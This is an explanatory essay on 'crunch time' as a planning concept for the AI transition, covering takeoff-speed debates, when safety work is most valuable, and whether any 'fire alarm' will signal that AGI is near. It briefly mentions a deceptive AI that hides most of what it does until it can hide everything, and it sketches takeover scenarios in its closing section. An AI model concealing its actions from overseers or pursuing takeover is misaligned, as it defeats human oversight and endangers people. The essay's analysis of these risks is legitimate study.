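# Crunch time as a planning concept for the AI transition

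## What crunch time means, and how gradual change can still bunch decisions together

Crunch time, in writing about advanced artificial intelligence, is a limited period when the decisions that shape the outcome of the AI transition are unusually concentrated and people can still influence them. In ordinary English, the phrase means the last push before a deadline. People working to reduce AI risks use it for planning. A researcher deciding whether to start on a problem now or in three years needs some view on whether effort will matter more later, and so does a foundation deciding how much money to hold in reserve.

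Writers disagree widely about how long crunch time lasts. Eli Tyre's *How do we prepare for final crunch time* (2021) used "crunch time" for this whole century and "final crunch time" for a last stretch of a few months to a few years. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, a forum post from January 2023, considered one version lasting five years and another lasting a single day.

The 2023 post also describes crunch time in terms of all the decisions that affect how the arrival of very powerful AI turns out, spread along a timeline. Some decisions matter more than others, and some are easier to influence, depending on who you are and whom you know. Nobody can influence past decisions. Crunch time is a hump in this distribution, a period when important decisions that somebody can still affect fall close together. A reader of the post gave examples: whether to release a particular model on a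 particular day, whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), what a law on AI requires, and what engineers do when a system behaves badly.

The usual word for what rises during the hump is leverage, meaning how much a given unit of work, money or delay changes the outcome. If leverage does rise, the label "crunch time" is useful because it gives many scattered people the same cue to switch from building skills and positions to acting directly.

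### Transformative AI, AGI and takeoff

Holden Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* page notes that this definition is based on AI's effects on the world, whereas two related terms describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is far more capable than humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Alignment is the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals people intend, and much of the worry about the transition is that developers will build these systems before solving it.

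People use the term AGI to mean different things. In an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra described a panel where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of about ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them, they switched to a much milder definition of AGI. Someone who uses the milder definition has no particular reason to expect a crunch.

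Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI that is far more powerful. A continuous, or gradual, takeoff has no sudden jumps but may still be fast. An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Cotra said that people worried about extinction tend to expect AI to overturn society in perhaps five years, one year, six months or even a week, while those who want to speed AI up tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread by default.

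### Christiano's slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known defence of gradual change doesn't support the conclusion that gradual AI improvement would leave time to adjust at every point and so prevent a crunch.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made that defence in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of about 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so in a "slow" takeoff the economy grows more than six times as fast as today's and then speeds up further.

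The test is based on the idea that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely valuable, so people would use it, and the world would be changing visibly before the most powerful systems arrived.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, went through the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is bad-tempered in places but useful. Yudkowsky grants that there will be precursors, but the two disagree about how far in advance the precursors will appear and whether they will do anything that matters. For example, the first critical nuclear pile, in Chicago, had an almost-critical precursor, but it existed only an hour earlier.

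Yudkowsky's central analogy comes from the same physics. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons sets off the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of each generation relative to the last. Raising the factor from 0.999 to 1.001 takes almost no change in the design. But after 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about a 22,000th of its starting size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. On this view, AI that improves AI could behave the same way, and a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month, or possibly an hour.

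The circumstances around AI development could also make gradual progress have sudden effects. A deceptive AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. Regulation might also keep useful precursors off the market. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay on trend right up to the end.

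Christiano answered by considering how fast AI research moves. At some point AI makes the whole field, humans and machines together, twice as productive at further AI progress. Doubling that pace again may take another six months, and the next doubling three. Machines would overtake human researchers at about the time the two work equally fast, when a doubling of capability takes something like a year. He saw no reason for this to wait until a doubling took ten seconds. And if some system could explode in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have exploded first.

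They also argued at length about why humans have had so much more effect on the world than chimpanzees, despite having similar brains. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying very hard to make their products useful and will find any easy improvement early. Yudkowsky answered that the small change still exists among the possible designs, whatever evolution was selecting for, and developers might run into it.

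Christiano has the stronger argument about the feedback loop. As Alexander notes, the reactor analogy lacks an equivalent of neutrons dying away. An AI that helps a programmer a little has already made research a little faster, and nothing obvious makes that gain vanish. Only the point about measurement in Yudkowsky's reply holds up. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The same rate of progress leads to a minor paper in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, and transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

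The economy could hide gradual progress in a similar way. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides output into a part driven by AI and everything else, and observes that the AI part may barely register until just before it takes over. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI part starts at 0.1 per cent of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest stands still. Total output grows by about 1 per cent in the first year, 9 per cent in the second and 82 per cent in the third, so anyone watching only the total would have very little warning.

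### An illustration: ten doublings

Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that AI ability doubles ten times on some agreed scale. The first doubling takes 24 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the second takes 18 months, the third 13.5, and the tenth less than two. A body that governs AI, perhaps a company board or a committee of ministers, makes one decision every three months.

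| Doublings | Ability, starting from 1 | Time taken | Quarterly decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | 1 to 32 | about 73 months | about 24 |
| Last five | 32 to 1,024 | about 17 months | about 6 |

Every doubling follows from the last by the same rule, and a chart of the doublings would show a smooth curve with no jumps. Yet the second half of the doublings takes less than a fifth of the total time. The body then has a quarter as many chances to respond as it had during the first half, and the tenth doubling could start and finish between two meetings.

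The decisions bunch together because the doubling time shrinks. Had every doubling taken 24 months, both halves would have lasted ten years and the body would have had 40 decisions in each. Growth would still have been exponential, but there would have been no bunching when progress is counted in doublings. If doubling times shrink faster, the bunching is much worse. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If the halving somehow continued through ten doublings, the last five would take about three weeks.

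Much depends on whether later doublings come faster, and the feedback loop alone does not guarantee that they will. Better AI speeds up the search for improvements, but the easy improvements are found first, and the rest are harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the search speeds up, doublings take longer and the crunch never forms. Cotra describes economists who make a similar argument from history. Electricity, television and the computer all arrived without lifting growth in the richest economies above roughly 2 per cent a year, and some bottleneck always turned up. Their opponents examine the specific bottlenecks and conclude that they might bring growth down from an extreme peak without holding it anywhere near 2 per cent.

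In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimated the length of takeoff, measured from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In the accompanying *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 50 per cent chance that this takes under three years and 25 per cent that it takes under one, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. When Davidson applied the same 20 and 100 per cent thresholds to AI research instead of the whole economy, the chance of under three years fell to about 30 per cent. Davidson expected automation to reach AI research first, so the length of the decisive period depends partly on which starting point is used.

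### Fast progress is not the same as bunched decisions

Even if most technical progress comes at the end, it doesn't follow that the decisions people can influence will fall in the same months. This is easy to miss because the curve of progress is so striking.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years, raising important and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Its examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races for resources in space, and digital beings with moral claims. Forethought's newsletter version uses the more cautious figure of a century of progress in a decade and cites growth in AI cognitive labour of more than twentyfold a year. It seems right, at least, that if new weapons arrive within a few years of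 each other, somebody will have to decide what to do about each of them within those years.

But people may have little power to change a decision by the time it is needed. The choices that matter most might come early, when developers settle on a method or legislators write the rules that later officials inherit. In the illustration, the 24 early decisions could fix most of what the last six can do. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* raises this possibility. It also suggests that people's influence might decline gradually as AI takes over more of the work, that there might be several humps, or that the hump might come at different times for officials in Washington and staff inside an AI company.

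A slow takeoff could involve many decisions and still offer little control over the result. Alexander expects such a world to offer many chances to affect things, but he expects political and economic competition to mostly determine the outcome. The quarterly timetable in the illustration could change, however, since a board can meet every week in an emergency. The doubling curve doesn't show whether institutions would give the board the information and authority to do anything useful at those meetings.

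### What a planner must believe in order to save

Anyone who saves work, money or the option to delay for crunch time is betting that crunch time will come, that people will notice it, and that what they saved will be usable then.

The bets multiply. Say a planner gives each of them a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have come good. The chance of all three is then about 34 per cent. If the savings are worthless in every other case, a unit saved has to do about three times as much good in crunch time as it would do today, just to break even. Savings that keep some value in other futures face a lower bar. (The 70 per cent is made up. The multiplication applies whatever the numbers are.)

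Crunch time will come only if technical progress accelerates and that acceleration bunches important decisions together. Even then, people may not notice that it has begun, because a smooth curve has no obvious starting point and there may be no "fire alarm", meaning a signal that tells everyone at once that AGI is close. The 2023 post contrasts a world where one's probability that crunch time is under way jumps from 5 to 65 per cent with a world where it hovers at 48 per cent indefinitely. In the second world, a careful person might never use what they had saved for crunch time. Key facts may also be private to one AI company, so that a few people know while everyone else goes on saving.

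The growth curves give the least information about usability. Tyre's post notes that alignment researchers will need to be working at the frontier of AI, in positions where developers can build their results into the systems they deploy. Money in a bank account does not put them in those positions. Plans can also become outdated. Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who warns that in a smooth takeoff nobody can assume the strategic landscape will stay the same until a plan is ready. Administrative delays matter too. If a foundation needs six months to approve a grant and hire the people to carry it out, about a third of the period covered by the last five doublings would pass before anyone started work.

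## The first arguments about when to do the work, 2010–2015

In the earliest use of the phrase that later writers cite, people had nothing to save up for, because crunch time had already begun. Yudkowsky filmed the remark on 11 December 2009, according to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, while answering questions from readers of Less Wrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. It went online the next month. A reader had asked whether an intelligent person had only two legitimate occupations: working directly on the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, or making as much money as possible on Wall Street and giving most of it away. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," reads the answer in the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, which goes on to compare the present to the hour before a final exam. (Tyre, whose "final crunch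 time" is a riff on the remark, quotes it with "whole" instead of "entire".)

Yudkowsky said this hour might last a decade or 30 years. Another reader asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Yudkowsky declined to give a range, and said only that their own behaviour fitted neither a belief in doom tomorrow nor a belief that the work could safely take until 2050. A commenter on the *Less Wrong Q&A* pointed to an estimate by Shane Legg, who would soon co-found the AI company DeepMind, that human-level AI copied from the brain's structure was most likely to arrive around 2028.

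Yudkowsky argued mostly that civilisation was putting so little effort into making AI safe that one more person working on it would do far more good than one more string theorist. That would be as true with 30 years left as with ten, so it doesn't help decide whether to do the work this year or in five years' time.

Yudkowsky thought a sudden flood of billions of dollars would mostly produce noise, because few people can work well on a problem where they don't quickly find out whether they were wrong. If so, it would be hard to turn a large reserve of money into good research at the last minute. Yudkowsky also suggested that a donor earning $500,000 and living on $50,000 should keep $100,000 instead, because more people would follow a comfortable donor's example. This costs $50,000 in donations per donor, which is made up if every eight such donors inspire, on average, one more.

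### Bostrom's philosophy with a deadline

In "Crunch time", the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which problems could wait.

Bostrom treats a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would have been, so its value lies in having the answer sooner. That value can be tiny even when the answer is profound. If a mathematician proves a theorem that somebody else would have proved five years later, the world gains five years' use of it. In much of pure mathematics, nobody would have used the theorem for anything in those five years.

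The prospect of superintelligence strengthens the case for waiting. Superintelligent machines, or even moderately enhanced humans, would be much better at fundamental questions than anyone alive. So a philosopher who wants to know the ultimate nature of reality may do best to set the question aside and help ensure that competent successors exist to answer it. Metaphysics and string theory can wait, but people need a method for controlling superintelligence before the intelligence explosion.

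Besides urgency, Bostrom wants problems whose solution would help across a wide range of scenarios, and where a little extra effort makes a noticeable difference. World peace is urgent and important, but so many people already work on it, against such large obstacles, that a few more would change little. Solving some technical problems in AI would be harmful, because the solutions would speed up AI more than they would speed up ways of controlling it.

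Strategic analysis and capacity building do best on these tests. Strategic analysis means looking for "crucial considerations", ideas that could reveal that a seemingly helpful line of work is harmful. Capacity building means recruiting people and donors who take the future seriously and can change direction as they learn more. The benefits of both compound, so Bostrom wants them done early, even if that means somewhat less technical progress. He wants this partly to shape the field's habits before money and rivalry do. For example, he wants a project that has spent years on a promising design to abandon it if a different approach turns out to be a bit safer.

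Bostrom put technical safety research further down the list and warned that some of it could also speed up AI. He thought putting safety methods into practice was "not so relevant" in 2014. He also thought AI researchers should promise to increase their safety efforts if superintelligence began to look more imminent.

*Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, contains some good objections. One reader asked why anyone should prefer projects that help in many scenarios to projects that do the most good on average. The same reader gave a decent answer: people tend to overrate the benefits of their own plans, and a plan that depends on one particular future gives them more room to do so. Another reader thought Bostrom had the order backwards, because the hardest problems in the book concern what "value" means, and philosophy was the subject lagging furthest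 behind. Bostrom accepts that some philosophy bears on survival. But the objection shows how hard it is to separate urgent questions from those that can wait, because a question as old as what is good may need at least a partial answer before the deadline.

The promise to step up later has a more practical problem. Unless researchers say in advance what would make them start, they can keep the promise indefinitely without doing anything. The reading group also discussed Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu Research, who had compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars, because it might matter in hundreds of years but nobody could work on it productively yet. A reader replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to see, but that the moment when technical work on AI safety becomes possible might not be obvious and might come too late. The reader suggested that sceptical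 researchers name a trigger in advance, such as AI passing a certain test or expert opinion putting human-level AI within some number of years.

### Ord's five factors

In July 2014 Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord examined more systematically how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Of the five factors Ord names, only nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful, favours waiting.

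People see distant threats poorly. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe might then find that AI wasn't the main risk, that they had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Someone who starts later can avoid more of these mistakes.

Course setting favours early work because a movement heading the wrong way wastes more effort the longer it goes on. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. Self-improvement also favours early work because it leaves more time to use what is gained, as when a student takes a degree at 20 rather than at 50. For an organisation, self-improvement includes becoming less likely to collapse. Ord counts only improvements that last and take little upkeep.

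Growth compounds, so invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Movement building could do far better, and Ord thought that one early hour of it could well produce a hundred later hours. A movement's growth stops compounding once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined, and growing too fast can change its values or split it.

The remaining factor is serial depth, the extent to which work has to happen in sequence. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are. Deep research may be similar, so someone may need to start early. Ord was least sure about this factor, and noted that examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

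Ord advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, then shifting towards research on specific risks in later decades. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and supporters because people can redirect them once they see the threat more clearly. Ord still thought some early research was worth doing, mainly for its side effects. It could establish whether a risk was real, win academic respect, or give a young movement something concrete to show.

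Ord found it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Ord doesn't say what the tenfold figure is compared with. If it is also compared with later research, the two estimates together imply that an hour of movement building in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of technical research that year. Both figures are guesses made without a model, and Ord asked for somebody to build one.

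### What happens when the date moves closer

Ord's timetable depended heavily on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

That reading is too reassuring, because an expert who gives a 50 per cent chance of AI by 2040 thinks it is as likely to arrive before that date as after it. If it arrived before 2040, a decade of capacity building from 2014 to 2024 would use up much of the time available.

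The advice also changes a great deal if the expected date moves. Suppose the movement grows quickly, at 20 per cent a year. One hour then becomes a hundred in about 25 years, which fits Ord's timetable. But for a planner in 2026 who expects AGI in 2030, four years of the same growth turns one hour into only about two. To reach even Ord's tenfold gain by then, the movement would have to grow by 78 per cent a year. And if recruits need two years of training, anyone recruited in the last two years won't be ready in time.

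The argument for delaying research also weakens with four years left, because researchers can study systems much closer to the ones that will matter and are less likely to be working on the wrong thing. Serial depth becomes a more serious constraint, since a project with five one-year stages no longer fits, even with extra staff. The argument for course setting probably holds up best, because a good decision about direction can redirect everybody's remaining effort within months. Long degrees make little sense by then, though a short course might still be worthwhile.

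None of this helps much if nobody knows when AI will transform the world. Ord argues in a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, that there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date, and that this uncertainty matters even more for how people divide the work between them than for what any one person does. A group can have some members preparing for 2030 and others for 2045, which a single person can hardly do.

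In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, returned Ord's 2014 essay to its front page. A moderator asked whether the movement should have invested more in funding, power, general expertise and community size over the previous decade. One reader was reluctant to second-guess a marked success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and had several times withdrawn people and money from efforts that were growing well. Another would have invested more in community growth. A third thought that people who expect AI soon had more influence on the discussion than their forecasts justified.

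A handful of comments can't settle the question. Even if the first reader is right about the shortage, that mainly supports more recruiting in 2014, when recruits had many years to become useful. It is much less relevant to recruiting in 2026, for which the third reader's disagreement about dates matters more.

### Cotton-Barratt and the early scenarios

The problem with planning around 2040 was apparent before the forecasts changed. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that safety researchers might be giving too little attention to scenarios where AI comes soon, even though those scenarios were unlikely.

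People who are now children will have decades to work on AI safety if AI arrives in 60 years, but they can't help if it arrives in ten. As Cotton-Barratt puts it, "only we are in a position to mitigate early risks". An extra year of work on an early scenario therefore adds to a much smaller total, and the first contributions to a problem usually do more than later ones.

Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Each tenfold increase in total effort then adds roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so one extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

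"Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant 20 to 70 years away. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute then estimated four ratios:

| Ratio | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of today's work for AI soon, relative to AI later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work AI later will receive, relative to AI soon | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
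| Work already done on AI later, relative to AI soon | 1 to 10 | 3 |

One model counts only the direct effect of research. It multiplies factors for likelihood (0.22), usefulness (1.5) and total work (10), which gives 3.3. On those figures, work aimed at AI arriving soon is about three times as valuable as work aimed at AI arriving later, even though AI is less than a quarter as likely to arrive soon.

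The other model counts only growth. It assumes that work attracts more work, so somebody who makes a field 1 per cent bigger today leaves it 1 per cent bigger permanently. That boost is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, which removes the advantage of a small total. The comparison then depends on how likely each scenario is and how easily someone can add the 1 per cent, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work aimed at AI later now comes out about 50 per cent more valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

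The estimates behind the medians differ widely. In the direct model, using the lowest estimate for every ratio makes work on scenarios where AI arrives later about eight times as valuable, while using the highest makes work on scenarios where it arrives soon about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion, and made only a weak recommendation to do more for the early scenarios. The basic argument doesn't depend on the ratios, because people who start work after AI arrives can't help prepare for its arrival.

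Cotton-Barratt also saw a reason people would resist the recommendation. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of arriving soon, then in nearly all of the other 99 per cent of cases that chance will seem in hindsight to have been practically zero, and anyone who spent 20 years preparing for it will look foolish. A researcher who prepares for AI arriving later risks less embarrassment. But in the 2015 paper, "soon" means by 2035, so a planner who now expects AGI in 2030 is expecting the early scenario and has about four years left to do the preparation that nobody did in the previous decade.

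## Whether anyone would know that the time had come, 2017–2021

Anyone who plans to prepare later needs a way to tell when to start. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event short of a running AGI would make it clear to everyone that the time had come. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the essay's conclusion, that people can either act while they still feel unsure or wait until it is too late to help much.

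Yudkowsky was answering researchers who, like Andrew Ng, thought AGI was too distant for anyone to do useful work on its safety. In effect, they were proposing to start after some future event, but they didn't say which one.

### What a fire alarm does

The essay opens with a social psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, the researchers let in white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. Some participants were alone, some sat in threes, and some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier forum post, gives the results for all three set-ups.

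| People in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant | 75 per cent |
| Three participants | 38 per cent (3 groups out of 8) |
| One participant and two actors | 10 per cent |

If three people each had a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it about 98 per cent of the time. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98 per cent and the observed 38 per cent is far too big to be luck.

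Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. Everyone then takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, and Yudkowsky couldn't remember a single alarm that had turned out to involve a fire. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge, and Yudkowsky thinks it is why people leave the building.

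On this view, people who hesitate over AI are waiting for others to act, though they believe they are waiting for better evidence. Yudkowsky suggests a test for someone who gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within some number of years and finds this too uncertain to act on. The person imagines that everyone else on Earth gives the same figure and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty about the date wasn't what held them back.

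### Experts who were close and didn't know it

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before. These cases can't show how often experts make this mistake, because he chose them as examples of it. Plenty of people also said that flight was decades away when it was. But his argument holds as long as the feeling is a poor guide, and it misled even people who were about to succeed.

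A breakthrough comes when the best-informed people are ready, but most people know less and judge how close it is by what they know themselves. Three months before the first nuclear reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it. Physicists outside the project probably still thought a reactor was decades away when one was already running in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

Researchers also tend to judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard their work feels. Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow and laborious. In 2017 AI researchers made similar complaints about their own systems. Yet the most common answer to a question Yudkowsky asked on Twitter was that one graduate student could now do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. Companies pay researchers to work on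 whatever is still difficult, so the job always feels difficult, even as the field advances.

Yudkowsky doubted that many confident forecasts were based on any model of progress. After most of a panel of famous researchers agreed at a conference that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, researchers made a big advance on the schemas, though they didn't reach 80 per cent.

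In a 2017 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this within 44 years. They asked other researchers the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast was 121 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first.

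### Why milestones don't settle it

People can respond to any impressive achievement by deciding that the task was easier than it looked. They will often be right, because the first tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overrated. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general methods. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used more general methods and was a more serious sign. But others could still say that Go had turned out to be easy, and nobody could prove them wrong.

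The sceptics would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it, when their jobs stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine seemed generally intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky expected none of these to happen until AGI had more or less arrived, which would be too late to help.

This part of the essay has held up. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has managed all of them, and none produced wide agreement that AGI was near. But Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what respectable people would say. He thought that very near the end, it might become barely acceptable to say that AGI was 10 or 15 years away. Most of Cotra's 2025 panel expected AGI by 2030, though only in a mild sense of the term.

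Yudkowsky also thought that people who ignore a distant warning would handle a closer one badly. He borrowed a comparison from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw aliens on course to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Someone who really planned to start later could produce a timetable showing what they would do and how long before the landing they would begin, and someone who has no timetable is probably procrastinating.

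In the early days of MIRI, people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. So Yudkowsky told students who meant to give later to donate about $5 every three months, changing the amount and the recipient each time, to keep up the habit of deciding. He would tell anyone who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months on the best scheme they could think of, and to publish it. Both exercises are useful for people saving money or effort for crunch time, because they take little of either and show people whether they can still act.

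### Grace's reply

Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay but doubted that people need this kind of alarm, even for fires.

In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stays put even though an alarm is also ringing. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for instructions, then move quickly once a person in a vest gives them. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace also collected tweets from people ignoring alarms, although one reader of *Beyond fire alarms* pointed out that some of those alarms may have been drills.

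Grace suspects that fire alarms mostly work in more ordinary ways. They wake people up, they make an unbearable noise, and there is often someone in authority who will be annoyed if you stay. A dean can write a rule telling students to leave and not look frightened, because the dean isn't in a smoky room when writing it.

Without an alarm, people usually talk. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Embarrassment slows this down, but Grace thinks concern still builds if the danger is real.

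Grace gives several examples of people acting without one decisive signal. A few scientists were already worried about the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that there was strong evidence of its depletion, and some countries then banned CFCs, the chemicals responsible. A small number of biologists campaigned over the risks of combining DNA from different organisms, which led to the Asilomar conference on those risks, although other scientists opposed them to the end. Even a signal as clear as the bombing of Hiroshima had not led Japan to surrender by the time the US bombed Nagasaki three days later.

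Embarrassment may not explain the smoke experiment. Participants who stayed in the room said they had decided that the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Perhaps they were fooling themselves, but another experiment by Darley and Latane is harder to attribute to embarrassment. Over an intercom, participants heard someone having a seizure. According to the textbook account from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 85 per cent of them helped when they thought nobody else could hear, and 31 per cent when they thought four others could. Those others were in separate rooms and couldn't see whether the participant helped.

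Psychologists attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the job to somebody else. This is also a problem for any AI alarm, because everyone might hear it, feel no embarrassment, and still assume that somebody better qualified was dealing with it.

### How much of the argument survives

Grace is right that people have other choices besides acting now or waiting forever. Someone who finds today's evidence unconvincing can reasonably wait for more, and the lack of an alarm is no reason to pretend to be convinced. But Grace doesn't claim that a decisive moment is coming, and the reply gives no reason to trust experts' sense of how far away AGI is. Yudkowsky's case against relying on that sense didn't depend on the smoke experiment.

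Gradual concern may also be too slow. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs worldwide, came in 1987, eleven years after the Academy's report. A crunch lasting a year or two would end long before such a process finished. Grace concedes in a footnote that she expects people to coordinate on AI later than she would like, and she suspects it will be too late.

Her most useful suggestion is that people can build alarms. They could choose measurable benchmarks in advance, get respected authorities to agree on the precautions to take when AI reaches them, and publish how close it is. A company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the power to stop a project. This goes further than asking sceptics to name a trigger, because someone other than the sceptics would be responsible for enforcing it.

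It would still be hard to get everyone to accept the same benchmarks. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* sets a lower bar, counting as a fire alarm anything that makes 90 per cent of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time. Such an event might still leave governments and the public unmoved. Timing is also a problem. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early achievements that would warn of AGI, but a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, questioned whether there would be enough time between the canaries and AGI.

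### Kokotajlo's point of no return

How much time is enough depends on when people can no longer change what happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, called this the point of no return in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* and defined it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much. That day could come years before any machine is visibly in charge. For a student considering a long degree, the relevant question is therefore whether they will graduate before that day, rather than before an eventual takeover.

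Kokotajlo's first example is a company that has built a superhuman AI and is keeping it contained. Nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them not to. In another example, much weaker AI spreads through the economy and makes so much money that nobody can win the political argument for slowing down, even though safety research is falling behind.

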